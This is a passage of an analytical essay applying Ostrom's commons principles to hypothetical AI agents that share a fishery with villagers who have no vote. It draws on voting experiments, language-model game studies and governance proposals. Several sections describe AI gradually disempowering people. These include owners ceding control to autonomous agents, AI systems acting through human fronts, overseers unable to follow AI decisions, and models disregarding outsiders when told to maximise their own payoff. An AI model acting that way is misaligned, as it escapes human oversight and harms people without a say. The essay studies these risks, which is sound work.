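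Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, a record at the time. This was 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month's total is weak evidence of whether the cap worked, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The cap can also reduce the number of papers from the busiest submitters while the total keeps growing, if enough new people submit.

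The cap on submissions needs very little monitoring because it limits only quantity, so nobody has to decide whether AI wrote a paper or whether the paper is any good. It does require each submitter to have a lasting identity, since a limit per submitter works only if each submitter is one person. Japanese villages kept a register of households for the same reason. Part of the burden falls on careful researchers who happen to have three good papers in a month, and an easy way to request an exception would matter to them.

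### Whom the monitor answers to

People still write the rules at both arXiv and Wikipedia and can change what the monitors look for. On the lake, the agents would do both, and Ostrom's fourth principle would make the monitors answerable to the agents.

Making monitors accountable to the users works well in human commons because people who need the resource want an honest account of its condition. Agents would also want an honest account, but only of the things they need. In the earlier numerical example, patient agents kept enough fish to sustain their catch but too few to keep the villagers' water drinkable. A monitor working for the agents could truthfully report that the stock was steady and nobody was cheating, but it would have no reason to test the water.

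The villagers would also have trouble complaining. Ostrom's sixth principle calls for quick, cheap hearings for users and their officials, and the villagers are neither. Similarly, only traders could file a complaint with the court in Ng and Shen's market.

Monitoring can protect outsiders when the rules cover harm to them. The sanctions in *Institutional AI* target sellers who collude, which protects buyers. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents had to follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards, including a ban on deceptive claims. These rules exist to protect the audience. Rival agents did some of the policing, because each gained when a competitor was removed. Agents on the lake might report one another for polluting the water for equally selfish reasons, if a rule banned it and the monitors tested for it.

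Nothing in Ostrom's principles prevents this. A later version of the fourth principle, in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, requires only that monitors be "at least partially" accountable to users, which allows them to answer to the villagers too. The position paper from ICML says that people should have a say in the values of agent institutions as long as they bear the consequences. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly calls for legitimate human authority over the goals of such institutions and the risks they may take. But the agents' operators are human too, and monitors that reported only to them would probably continue to count only the fish.

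## Whether voters protect people who have no vote

The agents' monitors would test the villagers' water only if the agents voted for a rule that required it. Economists have run experiments on whether people vote to protect others who have no vote. In the best-known experiment, those others are the people who would use the resource next.

### A pool for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) put people in groups of five and gave the first group a pool of 100 units. Each member could take up to 20 units and exchange them for money. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Later groups could neither reward nor punish earlier ones, so a purely selfish player would take 20.

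Most players were more considerate than that, with about 68% taking 10 units or fewer, a fair share of the sustainable amount. The pools still collapsed, and only four of the 18 that went on to a second group had refilled. Two were still full for the third group and none for the fourth. In most groups that emptied a pool, only a minority had taken too much.

Hauser and colleagues then ran 20 more pools with a vote. Each member proposed an amount, and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. In an ordinary commons game, selfish players would vote for restraint because they gain when everyone else holds back. Here they would have voted to take everything, so the result depended on players caring about people they would never meet.

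That concern weakened somewhat when acting on it meant taking less from the pool. The pool's chance of surviving each group fell by 14.6 percentage points when the share that could safely be taken was 10 points lower, but by only 4.6 points when the chance of another group was 10 points lower.

The vote also had to bind everyone. In another version, three members had to follow the median of their own proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked without knowing the result. When Hauser and colleagues simulated thousands of pools by recombining the players' choices, 1.5% of the pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one. An agreement among most of the lake's agents would therefore do little to protect the villagers if a few operators could stay out of it.

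### Why the median vote worked

A rough calculation suggests that a median vote can make a pool much more likely to be safe. Suppose 68% of people are considerate and groups of five form at random. Without a vote, a pool is safe only if all five members are considerate, which happens about 15% of the time. (This ignores very modest players, who can make up for a greedy one.) With a median vote, three considerate members are enough, and about 81% of groups have at least three.

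Voting also changed what people chose. The share who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88%, and at that rate about 99% of groups would have a majority proposing 10 or fewer. Many people will take less if others do but don't want to be the only ones, and a binding vote removes that worry.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, tried to separate these two effects. They recruited 415 people online for a similar game in which the pool refilled only if a group took 40 units or fewer. Some players knew this limit, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. When groups knew the limit, the pool refilled 16.7% of the time without a vote and 87.5% with one. Balmford and colleagues then ran simulations in which they regrouped the players at random and applied the median rule to choices made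 without a vote.

| Simulated groups | Pools refilled, limit known | Pools refilled, only a range known |
|---|---|---|
| No vote, and players take what they chose | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| The same choices, with the median applied afterwards | 32.8% | 55.8% |
| Players vote, knowing the median will bind everyone | 90.3% | 78.3% |

When players knew the limit, the median rule alone accounted for about 14 of the 71 points that voting added, and the rest came from people asking for less. When they knew only its range, the rule accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

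AI agents might not respond to a binding vote as people do. When people play repeated games with a shared pot, their contributions usually fall, largely because those who give become discouraged by those who don't. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven language models showed this decline. Seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, and three contributed the same amount. Huynh and colleagues likewise found that most models contributed about the same whatever the risk. A binding vote can remove the fear that others will cheat, but this won't change how agents behave if that fear isn't what holds them back. The vote could still restrain a greedy minority, but it might not make any agent more considerate.

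Later players also have an advantage over the villagers because they need the same thing from the pool as the voters do. Keeping the pool full meets the later players' needs, whereas agents can keep a lake full of fish and still leave the water undrinkable for the villagers. Voters may also protect later players more if they could become later players themselves, but an AI agent has no chance of becoming a villager. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), a 50% chance of receiving the pool again in the next generation made players more cooperative, although not when they also heard a recording of people chatting.

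Better enforcement also cannot fully replace concern for those who come later. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of the same generation punish one another in a related game where only later groups benefited from cooperation, and found that punishment helped only partly.

### Harm to bystanders

People who live at the same time as the users can fare badly too. Engel and Rockenbach (2014), in *Give Everybody a Voice!*, put four active players and three bystanders in each group and gave everyone 20 tokens a round. Active players could contribute 0, 10 or 20 tokens to a joint project. In the harmful version, each contributed token gave every active player 0.4 tokens and took 0.2 from every bystander. If all four active players contributed everything, each of them finished with 32 tokens and each bystander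 with 4.

For the first ten rounds, the bystanders could only watch. The active players knew their project harmed the bystanders, but they contributed about as much as players in another version whose project left bystanders unaffected. The difference was not statistically significant, though with nine groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Then all seven people voted on a non-binding recommendation for how much the active players should contribute. Contributions fell by 2.7 tokens per player where they harmed bystanders and rose by 3.1 where they did not. Only one of the nine groups in the harmful version recommended contributing everything, compared with six of nine in the harmless version. Players mostly followed the recommendations.

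This second half of the experiment is evidence for giving dependents a vote. Everyone, including the bystanders, voted before a new draw decided who would be active. People who had just been bystanders were more likely to vote for zero. The villagers are more like the bystanders in the first ten rounds, whom nobody protected.

Players did not reliably help bystanders either, even when helping also benefited themselves. In a third version, contributions benefited the bystanders. Six of nine groups voted for the maximum contribution, but many active players then gave less. They seem to have disliked earning less than people who had contributed nothing. In an earlier paper, *We Are Not Alone* (2009), Engel and Rockenbach found that active players contributed less whenever they risked falling behind the bystanders, whether the project helped or harmed them. Some of the apparent concern for outsiders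 in these games may therefore be concern about relative income.

People also seem to protect outsiders less when the outsiders are more distant. In *Those Outsiders*, Delaney and Jacobson (2013) studied groups of four whose joint fund did more harm than good overall. Each player could keep a token worth 2 cents or put it in the fund, which paid 1 cent to each of the four members and took 3 cents from each of two outsiders. Players contributed 47.3% of their tokens when there were no outsiders, 24.9% when the outsiders belonged to other groups in the same session, and 43.4% when the outsiders sat in a separate room and made no decisions. The difference between 47.3% and 43.4% could easily be due to chance.

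Players in the same-session version also knew that another group's choices might be costing them money, which may have made them more sympathetic. Even this sympathy was fragile. In a further version, members took turns earning extra from the fund, and they gave more to those who had been generous on their own turn. The other members then hardly reduced their contributions for the sake of outsiders, who could not return a favour. The villagers would be in the same position if the agents began trading favours among themselves.

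### Farmers at the top of the canal

Farmers near the head of an irrigation canal can take water before it reaches anyone else. They often let some through, possibly out of self-interest, because the canal needs regular repairs and farmers at the bottom have little reason to help maintain a canal that brings them no water. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) analysed how the two groups can bargain over this work in ways that benefit both, and examined evidence from irrigation systems in Nepal.

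Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012), in *Environmental variability and collective action*, turned the problem into a game for five players along a canal. Each player has 10 tokens a round to keep or spend on repairs. The canal's condition falls by 25 points every round, and each token spent restores one point. At 45 points or below, no water flows. If the players share the water equally, each can grow a crop worth 15 tokens. If those upstream take all they can use, the first two earn 20 tokens each, the third earns 19 and the last two earn nothing.

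The two players at the top of the canal cannot keep it running alone, because together they can spend at most 20 tokens on repairs, which is less than the canal loses. Anderies and colleagues calculated that a group would earn 978 tokens over ten rounds by cooperating. Purely selfish players would let the canal fail and earn 575.

*Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons* (Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, 2011) compared irrigation games in an Arizona laboratory with games in villages in Thailand and Colombia. In both settings, upstream players took more than an equal share. But when they took far more, downstream players revolted, so groups succeeded only if upstream players restrained themselves. The title likens upstream players to stationary bandits, who, unlike roving ones, have to leave their victims enough to go on producing.

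Downstream players in the village irrigation games had some influence even though players could not talk to one another, because they could contribute less. *Dynamics of Rules and Resources* (Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet) describes the design, in which 24 groups of five played the game with paper and pencil in six villages. *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012) reports that how equally villagers shared the water and how much they contributed affected each other.

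This protection depends on the downstream players being hard to replace. In the game by Anderies and colleagues, the top three players can together spend up to 30 tokens on repairs, and the canal needs only 25. If they did all the repairs and took all the water they could use, they would each finish a round with about 21 tokens, compared with 19 if all five players cooperated. They would therefore gain by leaving the last two without water, provided they could trust one another to keep up the repairs. A machine that repaired the canal cheaply would let the player at the top do without anyone else. AI agents that can do the villagers' work, or buy it elsewhere, would be in a similar position.

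### The voter in the middle

These experiments suggest that people without a vote can be safe if the median voter cares about them or if the users need something that only those people can provide.

Suppose five agents vote on a yearly catch quota for each agent, and the median proposal binds them all. Suppose also that the villagers' water stays clean as long as the total catch is no more than 50 tonnes.

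| What changes | Proposals, in tonnes per agent | Quota | Total catch | Villagers' water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 7, 10, 16, 20 | 10 | 50 | Clean |
| The greediest agent asks for twice as much | 4, 7, 10, 16, 40 | 10 | 50 | Clean |
| The middle agent asks for 4 more | 4, 7, 14, 16, 20 | 14 | 70 | Undrinkable |

Without a vote, the first set of proposals would have added up to 57 tonnes and spoiled the water, so the median rule protects the villagers from the two greedy agents. But it also makes the villagers' water depend on one voter. Once the middle agent has changed its mind, the two most considerate agents cannot lower the quota, which would stay at 14 even if they both proposed zero.

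Whether the middle agent prefers 10 or 14 depends on what it gains and what it risks. Let g be its gain from the higher quota and d the harm to the villagers, both measured in tonnes of fish. Let w be the weight it gives to the villagers' interests, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as its own. Let c be what the agent would lose if the villagers responded by withholding something it needs. It prefers the lower quota if

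w × d + c > g, or equivalently w > (g − c)/d

If the voters differ only in how much they care, the lower quota wins whenever the median voter's w is above this level. Here g is 4 tonnes. Suppose the harm to the villagers is equivalent to 40 tonnes. If the villagers have nothing the agents need, w has to be more than 0.1. If the villagers maintain the boats and each agent would lose 3 tonnes in a strike, w only has to be more than 0.025. If each agent would lose more than 4 tonnes, even agents that cared nothing for the villagers would vote for the lower quota.

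The condition requires the voters to know about the harm, and Rehm's ballots suggest that agents can be quite willing to approve a harm that comes later. The condition also assumes a majority vote. If changing the quota required unanimous agreement, one considerate agent could protect the villagers by blocking an increase, but one greedy agent could also block a cut.

### Many copies, one opinion

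Human voters differ, so a large electorate is fairly safe if most people are considerate. If 68% of potential voters are considerate and their views are independent, 101 voters chosen at random will almost always have a considerate majority. But if all 101 voters are copies of one model that votes the same way every time, the median voter has that model's disposition and the extra 100 votes add no protection.

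If copies of one model hold three of the five votes, their shared proposal will be the median, whatever the other two agents want. Counting votes by operator rather than by agent would not help if most operators had chosen the same model. An update to a popular model could then change the outcome at many lakes at once.

However, copies of a model do not always vote alike. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model represented three groups and was told to get the best payoff for whichever group it was speaking for. One representative made an offer and all three voted. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff. In games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Under a unanimity rule, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone.

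The same model would therefore approve an offer when it held one seat and oppose that offer when it held another. In later games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a representative voted against all 83 offers that would have reduced its group's points. Agents sharing a lake would presumably disagree in the same way about how to divide the fish. But their operators would all gain from a bigger total catch, and none of the agents would represent the villagers. Copies with similar instructions to earn money could easily vote alike on the size of the total catch, which is the question that matters most to the villagers.

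Ali also tested whether better information led to fairer offers. When the Qwen proposer saw how many groups would gain under each plan, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. Random choice would have done about as well, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. The proposer also needed all three votes, so it had a selfish reason to care about the count. Agents would have no such reason to care about a count of the villagers who would lose their water.

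### How much language models care about others

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how much weight language models give other people is mostly indirect, because it comes from games in which the others are fellow players or the groups those players represent. It can be read either hopefully or pessimistically.

Many models contribute generously by default, and developers train them to avoid harming people. If this behavior extends to villagers, a considerate model that holds most of the votes could protect them better than human voters would, because a greedy majority could never form by chance. It would also be much easier to test that model before it got a vote than to test thousands of people.

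On a pessimistic reading, models mainly follow a habit of dividing things evenly among the players, and their instructions can override it. In Huynh and colleagues' games without risk, most models contributed little or nothing once the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. Representatives played by GPT-4.1 approved offers that hurt a group they did not represent. Better reasoning may not help, since the early reasoning model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested contributed little. Acting on someone else's behalf may also reduce cooperation. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which letting elected representatives decide had this effect, and an AI agent is a kind of representative for its operator.

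For agents that run a commercial fishery, the pessimistic reading seems more likely to be right. Their operators would probably tell them to maximise profit, which is close to the kind of instruction that made models stop giving. But a model that won't give up a few units to other players in a game might still refuse to spoil a village's drinking water. If it wouldn't refuse, w depends largely on whoever writes the agents' instructions, and the villagers would need some way to influence the operators.

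## Higher authorities and the right to self-govern

A government could give the villagers some influence over the operators, since it can fine them or order them to switch off their agents. But under Ostrom's seventh principle, governments should not challenge the rules that users make for themselves. Under her eighth, which applies to resources that are part of larger systems, small self-governing groups are nested inside bigger ones. Because Ostrom left out cases in which users could do major harm to outsiders, she had little reason to ask how these principles might harm people who are not users.

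### What official recognition does

Recognition can take very little effort. At Alanya, officials simply accept the fishers' signed list each year. Ostrom points out that without recognition, a fisher who disliked a local rule could ask the government to overturn it. In a chapter of the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she adds that groups without recognition have sometimes lasted a long time, but have had to rely almost entirely on unanimity to change their rules. Under majority voting, anyone who lost could have called in the officials.

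Although Alanya's cooperative is recognized, it has neither the legal authority nor the money to bring every fisher under its management, according to the SES Library, a collection of case studies at Arizona State University. A cooperative at the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon, also on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, has much stronger rights. National law gives it exclusive use of the fish, so it decides who may fish and with what equipment, and it patrols the boundaries. The SES Library reports that fishing there has not approached the lagoon's sustainable limit.

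Governments that refused recognition often did great damage, as when they nationalised village forests and turned them into open-access resources. Ostrom blames part of this on analysts who look for enforcement by a government agency and, when they find none, tend to assume that nobody enforces the rules. Inshore fisheries had similar problems when national agencies presumed that they alone had jurisdiction over coastal waters.

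Giving control of a forest back to its users can help it recover. The Lincoln Institute chapter describes Jyalachitti, a forest in Nepal that was severely degraded in the 1960s, when it belonged to the state. In 1992 the government handed it to a group of local users, who wrote their own rules, and the trees have grown back considerably. At Dhulikhel, a similar forest that the state kept, users had no way to express their views on the rules, and conditions were getting worse. But a group can still be unfair after the government recognizes its right to govern itself. In some communities a local elite makes most of the decisions, takes most of the benefits and bears few of the burdens.

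### Bargaining with a judge in the background

A government can also do something between leaving users alone and taking over. Ostrom studied the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, where cities, companies and landowners were pumping water out faster than rain replaced it. Nobody wanted to be the first to stop, partly because the law left it unclear who had the better right to the water.

The city of Pasadena took the other pumpers in the Raymond Basin to court. The court asked a state agency to study the basin, and the agency found that the pumpers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, when the basin could sustain 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) If the pumpers failed to agree, the judge would decide who had to cut back, and nobody could predict the decision. Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to share the cut in proportion.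 In 1944 the judge made it binding on everyone, including a company that never signed, and appointed an official monitor.

The users came up with the terms, and the court set a deadline and had the power to bind holdouts. The neighbouring West Basin shows why that power was important. The city of Hawthorne refused to join an interim agreement there, and by 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its allotted share. The extra pumping saved the city at least $100,000 over the agreement's seven years and substantially harmed nearby pumpers.

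West Basin also shows that users may agree to smaller cuts than the resource needs. The official study put the sustainable yield at 30,000 acre-feet a year, but the pumpers based their agreement on rights to about 64,000, partly because they hoped to add to the supply. Water levels rose, except beneath Hawthorne, but a court that accepts whatever the users agree on relies on them to limit their use enough.

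Many of the people who depended on this water pumped none of it, but some had a say because they could vote for the city governments that did the pumping. The lake's villagers would have a similar say if their village council held some of the fishing rights.

### Power at some level

Nesting extends this arrangement to several levels. Irrigators in the Spanish systems that Ostrom studied belong to organisations on three or four levels, all within local, regional and national jurisdictions. Farmers on one small branch of a canal have different problems from the larger group that shares the main dam, and Ostrom thought that a system with rules at only one level might not last.

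Extra levels of governance do not help dependents who have no power at any level. The agents on the lake could form a council, join a council for the whole river and send delegates to a national one, and the villagers would still have no seat. Indian women had more success. They were outvoted in the village but had allies in state governments, which changed the membership rules of the forest groups.

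Subsidiarity, a common guide to dividing work between levels of authority, gives each task to the lowest level that can do it satisfactorily. This could go badly wrong with AI agents. They may be better than any ministry at counting fish, setting quotas and catching cheats, so a government that considered only competence would hand them everything. But whether they do the job satisfactorily depends on who is judging, and the villagers would probably judge them first by the condition of the water.

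### If the users are AI agents

If the government recognises the agents' council as Turkish officials recognise Alanya's list, the agents can adjust their rules quickly, and an operator who loses a vote cannot get the decision overturned. But recognition protects the users' rules from everyone outside the group, so the villagers cannot get decisions overturned either, and appealing to an outside authority was their best remaining option.

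Refusing recognition keeps that option open but wastes what the agents know. Suppose disease cuts the yearly growth of the lake's 1,000 tonnes of fish from 100 tonnes to 50. Agents with sensors in the water could reduce the catch the same day. A ministry that sets quotas once a year might leave the catch at 100 tonnes for another year, and the stock would shrink by 5%. This is a real loss, but the fish could recover from it, whereas the villagers could be without clean water for as long as the agents' rules stood.

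Considerate agents may need a higher authority too. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on get the catch. They argue that well-behaved agents will lose out in the same way unless someone also governs the conditions under which agents meet.

It therefore seems better for the government to recognise only some of the agents' decisions. It could let them choose how to divide the catch, as it would with fishers, but keep the power to set the minimum stock and hear complaints about the water. That protects the villagers as long as the government has a reason to use its power for them.

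### Why governments have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this reason may weaken. According to the paper, states have served people partly because states needed them, and AI could remove that need without any AI system rebelling or plotting.

People influence a state deliberately, for instance by voting. They also influence it because it can't run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to extend political rights if it needs a large army. Even a dictatorship relies on human police officers, who may refuse an order.

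AI could take over each of these roles. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would make protest easier to prevent and leave fewer people who could refuse orders. AI systems could also draft laws, advise the politicians who pass them and carry them out, until citizens could no longer follow what their government was doing. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on government decisions. States that didn't automate might fall behind their rivals, and automation would also give them cheaper administration and more obedient staff.

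The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which relies more on income such as oil revenue than on taxing its citizens. It can use that money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and it has less need to listen to everyone else. In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may live comfortably but have little influence. In the worse one, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

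The argument applies to the lake. Suppose the agents' fishery pays 60% of a region's taxes and the villagers pay 1%. Closing the fishery to protect the villagers' water would then be very expensive for the regional government, even if the villagers and their neighbours cast most of the votes.

### Objections and replies

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, accepts most of the argument but doubts that the link between taxes and political power is crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remark in the 2012 US presidential campaign about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks it matters more that people can strike, rebel or stop turning up for work. But AI would weaken these powers too, so his objection changes the explanation more than the conclusion.

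The evidence from rentier states is also mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government gets its money. If so, the villagers probably have their best chance of getting legal protection while the government still needs people like them.

The economist Tyler Cowen has objected to the paper too. As Mowshowitz reads him, Cowen assumes that people will control the AI systems because they own them, and that AIs could threaten people only by coordinating. Mowshowitz replies that owners who make the decisions themselves will lose to owners who let their systems act alone, so people will lose control even if they keep ownership. He adds that the AIs would need no more coordination than people manage today. His reply depends on how strongly owners compete, and a rule that bound all of them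 could weaken that competition. The dispute matters less to the villagers than it might seem, because an operator with perfect control over its agents could still choose to ruin the lake.

A more optimistic objection is that people can lose relative power without becoming worse off. Europe's aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many stayed rich. People could similarly live on land, shares and pensions while AI systems did the work, with the law protecting their property. But somebody has to enforce the law, and the argument is about why a state would keep doing so for people it no longer needed. The law would also protect only what the villagers own, and most of what they get from the lake, including the water, is probably not their legal property.

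*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while governments and firms still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their influence.

None of these objections seems decisive to me, but the argument is a forecast, and no state has yet automated enough to test it. Proposed remedies include taxing AI revenue to support people, requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. Mowshowitz doubts that these would work. An AI system could find a willing person to act as its front, and human overseers who can't follow a decision are unlikely to block it, especially if they could lose their jobs for slowing things down. Kulveit and colleagues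 themselves write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Separate markets for agents

Some researchers would limit the damage by keeping agents' institutions partly separate from human ones. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox is permeable if it and the human economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, permeable sandbox to emerge by accident unless people design something better.

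One worry is that a crisis among agents could spread to the human economy, as when automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010. One safeguard is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. But a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents are supposed to do things for people.

A separate currency for the agents can contain a financial panic, but it would not protect the villagers, because the agents' boats would still take fish from the lake. Any commons that people depend on connects the agents' economy to the human one in the same way, however carefully the money is separated.

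Tomašev and colleagues also consider giving every user's agent the same starting budget to bid for shared resources. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one, who would need some additional mechanism. Villagers without agents therefore get no power from the auction itself.

Disputes would go first to automated overseers, which would enforce basic rules and look for signs of fraud or systemic risk. An automated second stage could freeze accounts while it gathered evidence, and human experts would see only the most complex, unusual or serious cases. This would work well for a sudden fraud, but water that gets slightly worse each year might never trigger an alert, so the villagers would need a way to complain directly to the human experts. One of the paper's suggested pilot projects, in which agents allocate water in a farming district, would be a good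 place to try this.

### Blueprints for agents and for shared AI

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, proposes a full set of institutions for agents that meet on the open internet. He thinks Ostrom's framework concentrates on particular sets of rules and lacks a systematic way to check that every necessary institution exists. He instead derives a list of 64 functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that a society has to secure resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. In the network of agents built around the OpenClaw software, he finds at most 19% of these functions, mostly technical infrastructure with almost no active governance.

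Ruan's design puts human values at the top and aims to keep humans able to correct the agents. Most agent experiments offer less than that, but "humans" could mean the operators. A village harmed by the agents' decisions gains power only if the institutions give it a say.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses Ostrom's principles more directly, as rules that align a firm's AI agents and people with its goals. Harré also wants institutions to spread opportunity widely. But rules that make agents serve a firm's goals protect outsiders only if those goals include protecting them. For example, a fishing company could apply all eight principles to its own agents and, as a result, deplete a lake more efficiently.

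*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reverses the roles, with groups of people governing the data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy that AI needs as shared resources. Under the seventh principle, the law should then recognise the trusts, cooperatives and foundations that people set up for this purpose, which would give power to people instead of protecting agents from them.

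Some of these bodies give power to people who may never use the AI system. In a data trust, for example, a trustee manages pooled data and has a legal duty to the people the data describe. The villagers would benefit if they belonged to a cooperative that owned the fishing agents or the computers the agents ran on. Collective ownership by people elsewhere would not help them much, since a cooperative of city investors might want as many fish as any company. Garrido-Merchán sees a bottleneck in the compute layer, so villagers who pooled their data might still have to rent computers from a large firm.

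### Who answers for the harm

An AI agent currently has no legal standing to be sued or fined, so courts and regulators look for a person or company behind it. A government that recognised the agents' council would in effect be recognising an association of their operators. It could let that association write fishing rules and still hold each operator responsible for harm to the villagers, much as a company can run its own affairs and remain liable for pollution.

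Tomašev and colleagues write that liability is hard to divide under existing law between an agent's creator, deployer and user, particularly when many agents cause harm together. For example, if 50 operators each take a little too much water, no single one has spoiled the supply. The researchers suggest treating such a group of agents as one accountable entity, as the law treats a corporation.

This would spare the villagers from having to prove which agent did the damage. But if the operators withdrew their earnings every week, the group might have no money left to compensate the villagers for a ruined lake. To prevent this, a government could require the group to hold insurance or a deposit before it fished, and make the operators pay whatever that did not cover.

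## Substitutes for a seat: guardians, guaranteed shares, shared incentives and AI representatives

A deposit would compensate the villagers only after they had lost their water. Other arrangements try to prevent the harm without giving them a vote. A guardian could speak for them, or the rules could set aside part of the resource for them before the agents divide the rest. The agents' income could depend on how the villagers fare. An AI system could argue the villagers' case, and developers could train the agents to care about people outside the fishery.

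Four questions apply to each of these substitutes. Does anyone find out how the villagers are doing? Can anyone block a rule that would hurt them? Who appoints their protectors, and who can dismiss them? What happens if the agents ignore those protectors?

### Two people who speak for a river

The Māori tribes of the Whanganui River in New Zealand spent almost two centuries trying to regain authority over it. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled their claims partly by making the river a legal person, which can own property and go to court as a company can. Two guardians share the office of Te Pou Tupua and act in the river's name. The tribes nominate one and a government minister nominates the other. Each guardian serves for three years, and the tribes and the minister must both agree to dismiss one.

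The guardians must protect the river's health and well-being, which under the Act includes social and economic well-being. They must consult the tribes and report to them, and they can ask government departments for information. They also manage the parts of the riverbed that the state used to own. But they have no general veto. Officials who make decisions about the river must take its status into account and explain in writing how they did so, but the Act leaves the decision to them.

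The main gap is that becoming a legal person gave the river no claim to the water that a hydroelectric scheme diverts from its headwaters into another river, because the 2017 Act left existing water rights unchanged. Regional councils granted the power company Genesis 53 permits for the scheme in 2001, each for 35 years, and the High Court of New Zealand (2006) heard a dispute over them. The NZ Herald put the amount taken from the Whanganui catchment at an average of 17 cubic metres a second. With rare exceptions, rivers that are legal persons hold no rights to water, according to MIT DUSP's *Rivers as living entities*, a summary from the university's planning department. The NZ Herald reported that the first matters to need the guardians' attention were smaller ones, the removal of some power lines and a change to a cycle bridge.

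The Act seems to have changed how people plan projects. *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa* (Ireland, 2021) is a master's dissertation based on interviews with a handful of tour operators, planners and others who work on or near the river. Planning consultants had begun talking to the tribes before applying for permits. When a culvert under a state highway washed out, for example, they invited tribal representatives to the site to discuss the repair. The businesses had not yet had to change anything.

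*Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) studies two projects through more than 30 interviews. At the town's port, a group of local subtribes oversees how the redevelopment applies the Act, and the community has representatives on the governing board. A separate group of 17 members, only four of them from local councils, writes a strategy for the whole river. Genesis, a large user of the water, is also a member, so it has to meet with people who live beside the river. Cribb and her co-authors think these new institutions matter more than legal personhood. The tribes' own trust supported the research, which looked at who takes part in decisions rather than at the condition of the water. Choi, in *Reimagining riverine rights*, notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether such laws protect rivers in practice.

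Simon (2026) is much more critical in *The limits of legal personhood*, arguing that the state still makes the decisions and that only people it has approved can speak for the river. The villagers would face a worse version of this problem if the agents' council chose their guardian. But unlike a river, villagers can express their own wishes, so they could elect a guardian themselves and replace one who did a poor job.

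### A commissioner for people not yet born

Future generations can't elect anyone. Since 2015, Wales has had a law that requires public bodies to consider them, and a Future Generations Commissioner who encourages those bodies to do so. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), reviews the law's first decade.

The Commissioner's strongest power is to open a formal review of a public body. The body has to take part, supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. Sophie Howe, who carried out the only two reviews so far, told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action. A Welsh think tank said it was unclear whether the reviews themselves had changed anything.

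Reviews are also expensive, and the Welsh Government, which the Commissioner is supposed to hold to account, pays for them. A change in accounting rules has stopped the office from saving up for one. The committee called this unacceptable. It recommended that the next government consider letting the Welsh Parliament appoint and fund the Commissioner, and letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court.

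The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports one sign of the Commissioner's influence. All 13 of the country's public services boards, which bring together local public bodies, were working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the Commissioner's main report. This is the office's own account, and an assessment is only a first step. Members of the public told the committee that the law was making little difference to problems such as housing and river pollution.

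| | Whanganui River guardians | Welsh Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Do they find out how dependents are faring? | They consult the tribes and can ask government departments for information | The office monitors public bodies, which must supply evidence in a formal review |
| Can they block a rule? | No | No |
| Who appoints them? | The tribes and a minister, jointly | The Welsh Government |
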